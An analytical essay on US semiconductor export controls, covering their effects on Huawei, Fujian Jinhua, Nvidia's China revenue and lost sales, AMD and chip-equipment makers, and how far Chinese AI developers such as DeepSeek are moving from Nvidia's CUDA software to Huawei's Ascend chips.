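Export controls that hit the factory itself kept Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese company, from mass-producing memory chips as planned. The United States put it on the Entity List in October 2018, as the company prepared to start production. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers, and its Taiwanese technology partner stopped work.

CXMT, another new Chinese memory company with government backing, kept its access to American tools. It began production in 2019 and is now one of Huawei's most promising potential sources of high-bandwidth memory. The two companies also differed in other ways, such as Jinhua's heavy reliance on its Taiwanese partner and its fight against accusations that it had stolen technology from the American company Micron. But the contrast suggests that controls can be devastating if they are imposed before a factory is running.

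Export controls hold a company back less if it already has machines and experienced engineers. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) notes that commentators called the first Trump administration's sanctions on Huawei a "lethal blow". Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, after it lost access to Taiwanese factories, but in 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor that SMIC had made with foreign machines. The sanctions had set Huawei back about three years in high-end phones.

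*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) concludes that export controls have rarely stopped technology from spreading in the long run. That is probably true, but a delay of several years could matter a lot if AI keeps improving quickly.

### How much protection does Huawei get?

Huang argued to Patel that the controls have backfired, citing Huawei's "record year" and the number of Chinese chip companies that have gone public. Huawei's total sales are weak evidence about its AI chips because they include phones and network equipment. The listings are better evidence because investors are paying for new chip designs and may be counting on Nvidia being absent from China.

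For now, though, the protection adds little to Huawei's output. Suppose Chinese companies needed only half of the 3.4 million American chips they requested, and that this half included everything they would otherwise buy from Huawei. If all 879,000 chips that Washington approved had arrived, the companies would still have wanted the equivalent of about 820,000 H200s. Huawei's whole output for 2026 is the equivalent of about 880,000, so it could have sold nearly everything it made, though perhaps at lower prices.

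Unlimited American sales would be different, since Nvidia could then meet all the demand. But Beijing let in fewer H200s than Washington approved, so in 2026 the Chinese government was mainly responsible for protecting Huawei from competition with that chip, while US rules still protected it from competition with Blackwell.

The effect on prices may matter more. Each extra $1,000 of profit per chip would bring Huawei about $1.5 billion a year, roughly 6% of its 2022 research budget. Some of its recent price increases only cover the cost of scarce memory, so nobody outside the company can say how much extra profit the controls provide. Several thousand dollars a chip would make a real difference to Huawei's research, but it still wouldn't let SMIC buy the best lithography machines.

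Protection could outweigh the loss of tools if it made Huawei grow faster for long enough. Suppose, for illustration, that equipment controls halve Huawei's output but protection lets it grow by 60% a year instead of 40%. After about five years, Huawei would produce more than it would have without any controls. If equipment controls cut its output to a tenth, this would take about 17 years. The recovery would probably take longer in practice, because equipment controls also slow growth after the initial cut.

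Export controls would help Huawei more if Chinese companies learned to make enough high-bandwidth memory and good lithography machines. Huawei could then make more chips to meet extra orders, and competition from Nvidia would take orders it could have filled. CSIS mentions reports that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built an extreme ultraviolet machine, partly from old components, but a prototype is a long way from a tool that works reliably in a factory. SMIC's yields, if it published them, would be a better sign of progress than the number of patents.

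## What have the controls cost Nvidia and other US firms?

The controls cost Nvidia several billion dollars in 2025, mainly because it had already made or ordered H20 chips that almost nobody outside China wanted. Since then the controls have probably cost it much less than the lost Chinese sales suggest, because Nvidia can sell most of its output to other customers. The annual cost could rise to between $15 billion and $25 billion once supply catches up with demand, but only if Beijing would otherwise let Chinese companies buy freely. Other US companies have lost smaller sums, but many have found Chinese customers harder to replace.

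### The H20 losses

In May 2025 Nvidia gave investors three figures for the damage from the H20 order:

- A charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock and for parts it had promised to buy.
- $2.5 billion of H20s that it could not ship in the quarter to 27 April.
- About $8 billion of H20 sales that it had expected in the following quarter.

These figures add up to $15 billion, but the first is a cost and the other two are revenue, so adding them counts some chips twice. Suppose an H20 costs $5,000 to make and would have sold for $12,000. If Nvidia has already made the chip and can't sell it to anyone else, it loses the $5,000 it spent and the $7,000 profit it expected, or $12,000 in total. Adding the $5,000 write-down to the $12,000 lost sale counts the $5,000 twice and gives $17,000. If Nvidia hadn't yet made the chip, it loses only the $7,000 profit.

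Nvidia lost $10.5 billion in sales over the two quarters, so its loss on those sales was at most about that much. Part of the write-down should be added to this figure, because Colette Kress told analysts on Nvidia's call that the write-down also covered later orders.

The charge was $1 billion less than Nvidia had first expected, because it could reuse some materials. In the next quarter one customer outside China bought about $650 million of H20s, which allowed Nvidia to reverse $180 million of the write-down.

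The $8 billion was a forecast, but the loss seems to have been real. Nvidia sold no H20s to Chinese customers in the quarter to July 2025 (Paoli, 2025, *Nvidia earnings beat Wall Street’s sky-high expectations, but the stock fell*). Its revenue from customers headquartered in China fell from $9.7 billion to $4.0 billion in three months. Total revenue still rose, to $46.7 billion, but it would have been about 17% higher with the lost H20 sales.

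Losses after that summer are harder to blame on the US controls, because by then Washington was willing to license H20s and Beijing was telling companies not to buy them. The same is true of the $0.4 billion charge Nvidia took for unsold H200s in the first half of 2026.

Nvidia pays a 25% tariff on each H200 that enters the United States for inspection, and it has been unable to pass this on to buyers. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter to October 2026, so the tariff would be about $600 million if it applied to the full sale price. This is a loss for Nvidia's shareholders but not for the United States, since the Treasury gets the money.

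### Where does the $50 billion figure come from?

The "$50 billion China market" is Nvidia's estimate of what all Chinese customers will spend in a year on AI accelerators from any supplier, including Huawei and other Chinese companies. Nvidia did not explain how it arrived at the number.

What Nvidia could have sold depends on its share of that market:

| Assumption | Nvidia's share | Sales a year |
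|---|---|---|
| Bernstein's estimate for 2024 | 66% | $33 billion |
| H20 sales continue at the rate expected in early 2025 | About 60% | $30 billion |
| Huang's figure for May 2025 | 50% | $25 billion |
| Bernstein's forecast for the coming years | 8% | $4 billion |

Bernstein's 8% figure accounts for US restrictions, so it doesn't show what Nvidia would sell without them. The H20 figure is probably the most useful because it comes from actual sales and orders: $4.6 billion sold and $2.5 billion blocked in one quarter, and $8 billion expected in the next. Some Chinese buyers may have been stocking up before an expected ban, which would make the figure too high.

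However, $50 billion may now be too low an estimate for the whole market, since the RTX Pro cards that three Chinese companies ordered in 2026 would alone cost more than $35 billion at list prices. A reasonable guess is that an open Chinese market would be worth around $30 billion a year to Nvidia, if Beijing let its companies buy that much.

### How much of Nvidia's revenue comes from China?

China's share of Nvidia's revenue has fallen by more than half since the year before the H20 order. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2026 is mostly calendar 2025.

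| Fiscal year | Total revenue | China's share by billing address | China's share by customer's headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $26.9 billion | 26% | – |
| 2023 | $27.0 billion | 21% | – |
| 2024 | $60.9 billion | 17% | 20% |
| 2025 | $130.5 billion | 13% | 19% |
| 2026 | $215.9 billion | – | 9% |
| 2027, first half | $177.8 billion | – | 7% |

The billing figures come from Nvidia's older annual reports, and the full-year headquarters figures come from edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, an extract from a newer one. Nvidia switched from the billing method to the headquarters method in the second half of 2025. This raised its reported Chinese revenue for fiscal 2025 from $17.1 billion to $25.0 billion for the same sales.

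Billing addresses are misleading because large companies often have invoices sent to a subsidiary in another country. In early 2025 Singapore accounted for nearly 20% of Nvidia's billed revenue, but the company said it almost always shipped the products elsewhere. More than 99% of the revenue billed there for H100, H200 and Blackwell chips came from orders by US-based customers.

Where customers are headquartered is a better guide to who is paying, but a poor guide to where the chips go. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia earned $7.9 billion in revenue from customers headquartered in China, including Hong Kong, while its Hopper shipments to China came to less than $0.9 billion. Gaming and workstation products probably explain some of the other $7 billion, but they can't easily explain all of it, since Nvidia's worldwide revenue from everything outside data centres was only $7.2 billion.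 Much of the rest was probably networking equipment, or hardware that Chinese companies bought for data centres abroad or built into servers for foreign customers.

The drop in China's share of Nvidia's revenue also overstates how much business Nvidia lost. Between fiscal 2025 and 2026, revenue from China fell by $5.4 billion, or 21%, while revenue from everywhere else rose by 86%. China's share would have dropped to about 11% even if revenue from China had stayed the same.

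But Chinese companies would probably have spent more as AI grew. If China had kept its 19% share, it would have brought in about $47 billion in fiscal 2026, $27 billion more than it did. That is close to the $30 billion suggested by the H20 orders, though both figures are right only if Nvidia could have made the extra chips.

### Growing without China

Nvidia has grown quickly with little Chinese data-centre business. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, up from $57.0 billion a year earlier. That increase in quarterly revenue was larger than the $50 billion that Nvidia expected all Chinese buyers to spend on accelerators in a year.

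Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter, plus or minus 3%, which is more than Wall Street had forecast (Oreskovic, 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*). Its forecast assumes no revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centres. The quarter also includes an extra week, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026). Over a normal 13 weeks, the forecast would be about $121 billion, or 4% growth on the previous quarter instead of 12%.

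In December 2026 Nvidia said investors could no longer rely on its January assessment of its financial controls, though it had found no resulting errors in its published accounts, according to Open Magazine's *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Filing as Huang Inquiry Uncovers Financial Control Weaknesses* (2026). Any errors in these figures would have to be enormous to change the comparison with China.

Even though Nvidia grew fast under the controls, it might have grown faster with access to another large market. That depends on whether it could have made more chips.

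### What does a blocked sale really cost?

When a company can't make enough for everyone, selling to one customer means turning another away. Losing the first customer then costs the company the profit on that sale minus its opportunity cost, which is the profit from selling the same product to the next-best customer.

Suppose a new rule stops Nvidia from selling 100,000 chips to China for $30,000 each. Nvidia loses $3 billion in Chinese sales, but its actual loss depends on whether it can sell the chips elsewhere. If other buyers take them all at $28,000 each, it loses $200 million. If there are no other buyers and each chip costs $8,000 to make, it loses $2.2 billion if it hasn't yet made the chips, and the full $3 billion if it has.

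| Situation | Loss per chip | Loss on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Supply is short, so Nvidia sells the chip elsewhere | $2,000 | $200 million |
| Nvidia has spare capacity and doesn't make the chip | $22,000 | $2.2 billion |
| Nvidia has made the chip and nobody else wants it | $30,000 | $3 billion |

A 25% payment to the US government changes the result. Nvidia would keep $22,500 of the Chinese price, for a profit of $14,500. In a shortage, it would make $5,500 more by selling the chip elsewhere, for a profit of $20,000.

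The same reasoning applies if Nvidia uses the freed capacity to make a different chip, such as a Blackwell instead of an H200. The comparison is then between the profits each chip earns from the same amount of factory time or memory, whichever is scarcer. Newer chips usually earn more by that measure.

### Has supply been short?

Nvidia has said repeatedly that it can't meet all the demand for its best chips. When an analyst asked in May 2025 how much inference demand Nvidia could serve, Huang said the company was "on track to serve most of it". That November, he said in Nvidia's results that "cloud GPUs are sold out". In August 2026, the company told investors it was still "experiencing certain supply constraints".

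Nvidia's spending plans are stronger evidence than its statements. Its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. A company whose suppliers had idle factories wouldn't sign contracts like these. Revenue also doubled in a year while gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, stayed close to 75%, so Nvidia didn't need to cut its prices to find other buyers.

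However, Nvidia has been helping some of those buyers to pay. By July 2026 it had $99 billion invested in other companies, many of them in the AI business. It had also agreed to take up to $36 billion of computing capacity from cloud companies if they couldn't find better-paying customers. In August it guaranteed up to $105 billion in lease payments and related costs for data centres that OpenAI will use. Nvidia says in the same filing that many AI companies want more compute than they can finance.

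A sale to a customer who needs this kind of help is worth less than one to Alibaba or Tencent, which can pay with their own money. Nvidia may therefore make less profit on redirected sales than its margins suggest, especially if the AI boom ends and some customers can't pay.

Still, chip supply was probably tight enough in 2025 and 2026 for Nvidia to replace most of the lost Chinese sales of its most advanced chips with sales elsewhere, once it had time to adjust production.

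### When Chinese sales can't be replaced

The H20 is the clearest exception. The April 2025 order had no grace period, so Nvidia was left with finished chips and parts it had designed or bought for Chinese customers. For those chips, most of the lost revenue was a real loss. With a few months' notice, Nvidia would have avoided much of the charge, but Chinese companies would also have had time to stockpile.

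Nvidia may also have spare capacity for one product while it runs short of another. High-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor have been among the main bottlenecks in AI chip production. The RTX Pro cards that Chinese companies ordered in 2026 use neither, so losing that order wouldn't free much capacity for Blackwells.

The H200 rule, as written, creates a similar situation because it allows only exports that don't take chips away from American customers. If Nvidia meets that condition, American customers wouldn't have bought the exported chips, so blocking a sale could cost Nvidia most of the profit on it unless a buyer in another country takes the chips. Nvidia wanted to sell H200s even after paying the government a quarter of the price, which suggests that it didn't expect to give up more profitable business, or that it valued the customers for longer-term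 reasons.

The shortage argument also weakens over time. Nvidia can order more capacity if it expects more customers, and its $390 billion of commitments show how quickly it does so. With secure access to China, it would probably have ordered more. On $30 billion of annual sales to China, Nvidia would earn about $22 billion in gross profit at a 75% margin, or $15 billion if the government took a quarter of the revenue. Those amounts would equal 5–7% of Nvidia's current annualized operating profit.

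An estimated permanent loss of $15 billion or more a year is large, even for Nvidia. But the estimate is for a market without shortages or Beijing's import limits, and both were present in 2026.

### AMD and the equipment makers

AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips, had the same problem on a smaller scale. The April 2025 order also covered AMD's MI308, a chip the company had weakened for China. AMD took a charge of about $800 million and expected to lose $1.5 billion of revenue that year, roughly 4% of the total. It recovered some of this in the last quarter of 2025, when it sold about $390 million of MI308s to China and reversed about $360 million of earlier write-downs.

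The makers of chipmaking machines get a much larger share of their sales from China. After the October 2022 rules, Applied Materials and Lam Research each warned that they could lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion in sales the following year. The forecasts were reasonable for the restricted machines, but Chinese factories then bought huge numbers of machines for making older kinds of chip. China's share of Applied Materials' revenue rose from 27% in fiscal 2023 to 37% in fiscal 2024, and Lam's reached 42%.

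American companies might still have sold even more without the equipment controls, and some customers turned to Japanese and European suppliers, which Nvidia's customers could not do. Stockpiling may also have brought forward sales the companies would have made later. But Nvidia doesn't object to the equipment controls, so their cost is weak support for its argument against the chip controls.

The controls may also have cost US firms sales by provoking Chinese retaliation. Micron said that Beijing's 2023 ban put at risk about half of its revenue from customers based in China, equal to more than a tenth of its worldwide sales. If the ban was retaliation for US controls, one of the controls' largest costs fell on a company they weren't aimed at.

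### Estimates for the whole industry

The most careful study of costs to American companies is *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report by Crosignani, Han and colleagues. They identified US companies whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls, and compared those suppliers' share prices around each announcement with the prices expected from general market movements.

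The average affected supplier's shares fell by about 2.5% relative to that prediction, which cut its market value by $857 million. The loss across all the suppliers was $130 billion. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing later fell too. They also dropped Chinese customers that the controls didn't cover, and the study found no sign that they made up for this with new customers at home or in friendly countries.

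That last result suggests that companies can't always redirect their sales. Most of these suppliers, unlike Nvidia, didn't have buyers waiting for everything they could make.

The $130 billion is investors' estimate of profits lost over many future years, not each year, and they may have overreacted. The study mostly covers controls on particular Chinese customers from before the AI boom made Nvidia the world's most valuable company, so it doesn't measure the cost of the 2025 and 2026 chip rules. The bank has no obvious commercial interest in the answer, which makes its findings more credible than most estimates in this debate.

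The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, made a more alarming forecast in *Decoupling Risks* (2025). It estimated that losing all sales to China would cost the US chip industry about $77 billion in the first year. The industry would then cut research spending by $14 billion, or 24%, and employ about 80,000 fewer people.

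That scenario is far more extreme than the present controls, which let American companies sell China most ordinary chips for phones, cars and computers. The research figure also depends on ITIF's assumption, in effect, that companies cut research roughly in line with revenue. The $14 billion cut is 18% of the $77 billion in lost sales, close to the share of revenue that the US chip industry usually spends on research. Some companies would make such cuts, but one with large profits can pay its shareholders less instead.

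### Does lost revenue mean less research?

Nvidia hasn't lacked money for research. In the first half of fiscal 2027 it spent $13.4 billion on research and development, 62% more than a year earlier, even though China's share of its revenue had fallen sharply. In the same six months it spent $39.8 billion buying back its own shares, about three times its research and development spending, and another $42.4 billion on shares in other companies.

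Nvidia spent 7.5% of its revenue on research in that half-year. If it cut research in proportion to lost revenue, as ITIF's method implies, losing $30 billion of Chinese sales would reduce its research spending by about $2.3 billion a year. Nvidia could cover that with the money it spends on share buybacks in less than two weeks. In October it still had board approval to buy back another $227 billion of shares, enough to pay for more than eight years of research at the current rate.

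Much of the recent increase in Nvidia's research spending went to computing infrastructure, where spending more than doubled, while pay and benefits rose by 30%. A shortage of good engineers and of time on its own chips may now limit Nvidia's research more than a lack of cash does. Because of the controls, some of its engineers also had to spend time designing weaker chips for China, which did little for American technology.

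A stronger version of Huang's argument is about incentives rather than cash. Designing a new chip costs billions of dollars no matter how many Nvidia sells, so a larger expected market makes more designs worth trying. Buybacks don't refute this, because even a company with plenty of money has no reason to fund a project that won't be profitable. But Nvidia's revenue outside China grew by $91 billion in fiscal 2026 alone. An extra $30 billion from China would have added to an already enormous incentive, and it is hard to name a project that Nvidia dropped because it lacked that revenue.

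Companies with less cash and fewer waiting customers than Nvidia are more likely to cut research when they lose Chinese sales. The fall in profits and borrowing that Crosignani and colleagues found is consistent with this. If the controls are weakening American chip research, the damage is more likely to be at equipment makers and smaller suppliers than at Nvidia.

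## Are Chinese developers leaving Nvidia's software?

Chinese developers have mostly not left Nvidia's software yet. The leading ones now make their models run on Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's, but they still seem to prefer Nvidia for the hardest training. DeepSeek, the best known of them, may rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. That would hurt Nvidia, but there is little evidence for Jensen Huang's larger fear, that Chinese open models will lead the rest of the world to buy Huawei's chips.

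### Between the model and the chip

AI developers rarely write instructions for a chip directly. They describe a model in a framework, usually PyTorch, as a series of operations such as multiplying two tables of numbers. For each operation, PyTorch calls a kernel, a small program tuned to one kind of chip. The kernel determines how the chip divides the work among its processing units and when the chip fetches data from memory. A well-written kernel can be many times as fast as a poorly written one on the same hardware.

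Engineers can write kernels for Nvidia's chips in CUDA, which gives them the most control. They can also use a simpler language, such as OpenAI's Triton, and let a compiler work out the details.

| Layer | What it does | On Nvidia | On Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describes the model | PyTorch | PyTorch with an add-on, or Huawei's MindSpore |
| Serving engine | Runs a finished model for many users at once | vLLM, SGLang | vLLM-Ascend |
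| Kernel languages | Turn engineers' code into kernels | CUDA C++, Triton, TileLang | Ascend C, TileLang |
| Communication library | Moves data between chips | NCCL | HCCL |
| Base platform | Supplies ready-made kernels and controls the chip | CUDA | CANN |

Switching takes little work near the top of this table. A developer whose model uses only common operations may have to change just a few lines of PyTorch code, because Huawei's add-on passes each operation to a CANN kernel. Switching takes a lot of work when the model needs a kernel that doesn't exist for the new chip, or one that runs slowly or gives wrong results.

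### What it takes to switch

*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of a move to Ascend. Yu ran two versions of DeepSeek's V4-Flash model on 16 Ascend 910 chips, one that graded other models' answers and one that could also read images. Getting them to work took twelve patches to vLLM-Ascend, Huawei's version of a popular serving engine. One bug silently corrupted the model's output when its layers were split between two groups of chips. Yu also had to turn off several features that speed up the models, and the service sometimes crashed under heavy load.

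Yu did get both models working, and the image model scored at least as well as it had on its original software. Most of the trouble came from uncommon combinations of features that Huawei's engineers hadn't tested. An ordinary team would probably have similar trouble if it tried anything unusual. Huang made a similar point to Patel, saying that developers who use CUDA can usually assume a bug is in their own code rather than in "the mountain of code underneath".

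A chipmaker can fix such problems quickly, as the American company AMD has shown. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, tested DeepSeek's largest V4 model on several chips from the day of its release in April 2026. AMD's MI355X at first produced only one or two word fragments a second for each user, slower than most people read. After 26 days its throughput was more than 100 times as high. Almost all the gain came from AMD's engineers replacing generic PyTorch routines with kernels written for the chip.

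Even Nvidia's own serving engine couldn't run the new model reliably at first, because one kernel used a hard-coded number that was wrong for it. Nvidia's engineers removed the error message instead of fixing the kernel, so for more than a week the engine could produce nonsense on its default settings. But vLLM and SGLang, which independent teams maintain, ran the model on Nvidia chips immediately. Much of CUDA's advantage comes from the many people outside Nvidia who write software for it.

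Some slowdowns are harder to fix in software because they come from the chip. V4 stores most of its weights as 4-bit numbers, which older chips can't use directly. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a*, a September 2026 study of the smaller V4 model on AMD's older MI250, found that unpacking these numbers during use was one of the main things slowing the model down.

### Why training is harder to move

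Running a model mostly means repeating the same calculations on separate copies of it. If one copy crashes, an operator can restart it, as Yu did, while the others keep running.

Training also needs kernels that work backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change. Thousands of chips have to share their results at every step, so one slow or broken chip can hold up all the others. Small numerical errors can also build up over weeks and ruin the model. According to Shan and colleagues, DeepSeek wrote its own kernels for all of V4's operations so that the same calculation would always give exactly the same result. Anyone moving that kind of training to another chip has to reproduce this work.

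Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimated how Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell system, compares with Huawei's Ascend 950DT, chip for chip:

| Measure | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|
| Memory size and speed | About 2 times |
| Arithmetic speed, same number format | About 5 times |
| Running models | 2.9 to 3.3 times |
| Training models | 8 to 10 times |

The last two rows are rough because they were calculated rather than measured in a side-by-side test, but they fit what is known about running and training models. Running a model depends heavily on memory, where Huawei is closest to Nvidia. In training, Nvidia's faster arithmetic explains a fivefold gap, and the remaining factor of 1.6 to 2 reflects the time Huawei's clusters lose to communication delays, failures and restarts. Better software could recover some of that time.

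### What Chinese developers have done

DeepSeek's first serious attempt to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips failed. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged the company to use the chips for its next model, but it couldn't complete a successful training run, even with Huawei engineers in its office. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's for inference.

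Huawei began opening CANN's source code that same month so outside programmers could find and fix problems themselves. It has also tried to make its newer chips more familiar to CUDA programmers. Wccftech reported that the Ascend 950PR attracted much more interest from Chinese companies than earlier chips had, mainly because a new version of CANN allows CUDA-like programming. Wccftech added that large Chinese cloud companies still strongly preferred Nvidia, partly because of CUDA.

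Progress in inference has been impressive. When DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models around the start of 2025, only Nvidia's software could run them properly on the first day. Shan and colleagues found that V4 ran well on both Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's CANN from the start, and that DeepSeek immediately served some of its own customers from Huawei chips. Other Chinese chipmakers, including Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads, also announced support on release day, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026). But "support" may only mean that the model runs, as V4 technically did on AMD's chips that day too.

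Chinese developers have also made progress in training:

- iFlytek said in 2025 that it had trained its Spark X1 reasoning model entirely on Chinese hardware, and Zhipu said in January 2026 that it had done the same with an image generator, using Ascend chips. Both companies are on the US Entity List, so they had more reason than most to make the effort.
- In June 2026 the Shenzhen government said that a Huawei-led team had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*.
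- Meituan, a food-delivery company, said that it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, from scratch on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators.

Post-training is what developers do after a model has learned from its main body of text, such as teaching it to follow instructions. It needs much less computing power than pre-training, the initial stage, and much of it consists of running the model and scoring its answers. The Shenzhen result is therefore closer to inference than it sounds, although the team adjusted all of the model's weights. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, treated the result as an advance but said Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

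Meituan's LongCat is the strongest evidence that Chinese chips can handle pre-training at scale. Meituan didn't name the chips, but it said they had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which suggests Huawei's older 910B or something similar. LongCat uses about 48 billion of its parameters for each word fragment, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion fragments. At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per fragment, training took about 10²⁵ operations. Cunningham estimated that 50,000 such chips could do this in about 33 days, so it is plausible that Meituan used Chinese chips. But Meituan didn't publish how long the training took or how much time it lost to failures, and LongCat trails the leading models.

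DeepSeek apparently used Huawei's chips for some of V4's training but hasn't said for which stage. Cunningham thinks DeepSeek and Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, still reserve their Nvidia chips for the most important training runs.

### DeepSeek's plans

DeepSeek wants to change this. In September 2026 it released Ascend versions of several of its main programming tools, developed with Huawei's help. It also promoted TileLang, a programming language for AI chips, as simpler than CUDA and as a basis for "independent, self-controlled" software, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026). Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to be using mainly Huawei's platform by 2028, or even 2027. (Patel is Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster who interviewed Huang.) They call Huawei's software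 "already mature", which is hard to reconcile with Yu's twelve patches three months earlier. The two accounts may both be right, because DeepSeek has Huawei's engineers to help it with a few important models on the newest chips, while Yu was using older chips for something Huawei hadn't planned for.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in 2026 that CUDA's advantage was eroding quickly, according to extracts from a leaked transcript on a Chinese news site (凤凰网科技, *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）*, 2026). He said this was because AI could now write much of the code and TileLang made it easy to rewrite Nvidia's kernels. He said he was buying Ascend 950s partly to help Huawei improve its software. He predicted that within a year people would see that the bottleneck for Chinese chips was production, not software.

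But Liang also said he would buy as many chips as he could at a reasonable price, and that spending money on Nvidia chips was better than leaving it in the bank. He expected an Nvidia chip to stay useful for five years and a Huawei chip for three at most. So even a developer building an alternative to CUDA would buy more Nvidia chips.

The transcript deserves some caution. *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that DeepSeek hasn't officially confirmed it, although *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company suspended a funding round after the remarks spread online. Liang was also trying to raise money, so he had reason to be optimistic about chips he could get.

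There is no reliable count of how many Chinese developers use CUDA and how many use CANN. Nvidia and Huawei both advertise millions of registered developers, but someone can register with both and use neither. Purchases are better evidence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered millions of graphics cards from Nvidia in 2026. The cards all run CUDA, so these companies probably don't plan to abandon it soon.

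### Would Chinese models spread Huawei's chips?

On 15 April 2026 Huang told Patel that it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek came out on Huawei's chips first. DeepSeek released V4 nine days later. It ran on both Huawei's and Nvidia's chips on the first day, so the outcome he feared hasn't quite happened.

His reasoning needs five things to be true:

1. Chinese developers who can't buy enough Nvidia chips tune their models for Huawei first.
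2. Those models then run better on Huawei's chips than on Nvidia's, or at least give better value.
3. Buyers in other countries choose their chips according to which ones run Chinese open models best.
4. Huawei has enough chips to sell them.
5. Once they have bought Huawei's chips, they stay with them.

Developers are paying more attention to Huawei. Shan and colleagues say that DeepSeek designed V4 partly for inference on Huawei's Ascend chips. But *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model's technical paper, reports that DeepSeek tested one of the model's main efficiency techniques on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. The model's 4-bit and 8-bit numbers suit Nvidia's Blackwell chips very well, whereas Huawei's 910C can't use 8-bit floating-point numbers directly.

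Tuning a model for weak chips also tends to help it run on strong ones. V4 needs about a fiftieth as much memory as earlier designs to keep track of very long documents. Huawei's customers badly need this saving because their memory is scarce, but Nvidia's customers save memory too.

The claim that Chinese models will run better on Huawei's chips looks weakest. Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300 runs V4 and similar models about three times as fast as Huawei's 950DT. At prices of about $40,000 for the GB300 and $37,000 for the 950DT, the Nvidia chip would do roughly 2.7 to 3.1 times as much work per dollar. Huawei can compete on value inside China, where Nvidia's chips are scarce and sell at a huge markup. A buyer in Brazil or Kenya who can get Nvidia's chips at normal prices has much less reason to choose Huawei.

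Patel asked Huang how Huawei could win abroad with chips made on a much older manufacturing process. Huang replied that better transistors made Blackwell only about 75% better than the previous generation, but its design and software made it 50 times as good overall. AMD's hundredfold gain in 26 days also shows how much software matters. But it also shows that engineers can make up for a terrible start quickly, and Nvidia has far more engineers and outside help than AMD. If DeepSeek did release a model on Huawei first, Nvidia's customers would probably be at a disadvantage for weeks rather than years.

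Even buyers who want a model to work out of the box mostly wouldn't have to do the tuning themselves, because the people who maintain vLLM and SGLang do it once and give the result away. It would also be risky to choose a chip because DeepSeek currently runs well on it, since a chip lasts several years and the most popular open model often changes within months.

Huawei can't yet meet demand at home. By the time it can export in volume, probably late in the decade, AI may be writing most kernels. Liang sees this as a threat to CUDA, and Huang told Patel that Nvidia already uses "a ton of AI" to write its kernels. If kernels become easy to write, Chinese developers could leave Nvidia more easily. But Chinese models would also be easier to run on any chip, so tuning a model for Huawei's chips would do less to help Huawei sell them.

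Huang's argument would be more worrying for Americans if leading Chinese developers trained models in a number format that only Huawei's Ascend chips handled well. Other chips would have to convert the weights and might lose speed or accuracy. Huawei has already created its own formats, including an 8-bit one called HiF8 that the 950 supports. But DeepSeek says it wants as many people as possible to use its models, and it would lose most of its audience by training in such a format. Beijing could press Chinese developers to do it anyway, though there's no sign of that yet.

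### American developers who use other chips

The largest American AI companies also use alternatives to CUDA, which suggests that developers are less tied to it than Huang says. Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs. Anthropic trains and runs Claude largely on Google's and Amazon's chips. OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia, but it created Triton so that its engineers could write kernels without CUDA, and it is developing its own chip.

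Huang told Patel that Anthropic was "a unique instance, not a trend", and that without it there would be no growth in sales of Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. He also said that Anthropic used these chips in return for the billions that Google and Amazon invested in it when Nvidia wasn't ready to. By his own account, then, money was enough to draw one of the world's best AI developers away from Nvidia, despite the difficulty of changing software. The Chinese government can also offer developers money, and can put considerable pressure on them.

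Other American companies may find it easier to follow. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that Amazon's Trainium chips had become good for training as well as inference and now worked directly with PyTorch.

Huang makes a better argument when he says that most of the chips Nvidia sells to the big cloud companies go to outside customers, including tens of thousands of AI start-ups. A start-up with ten engineers can't spend months rewriting kernels, and it wants software that will run in any cloud, so CUDA is probably hard for it to leave. But the largest Chinese buyers, such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, look much more like Google than like a start-up.

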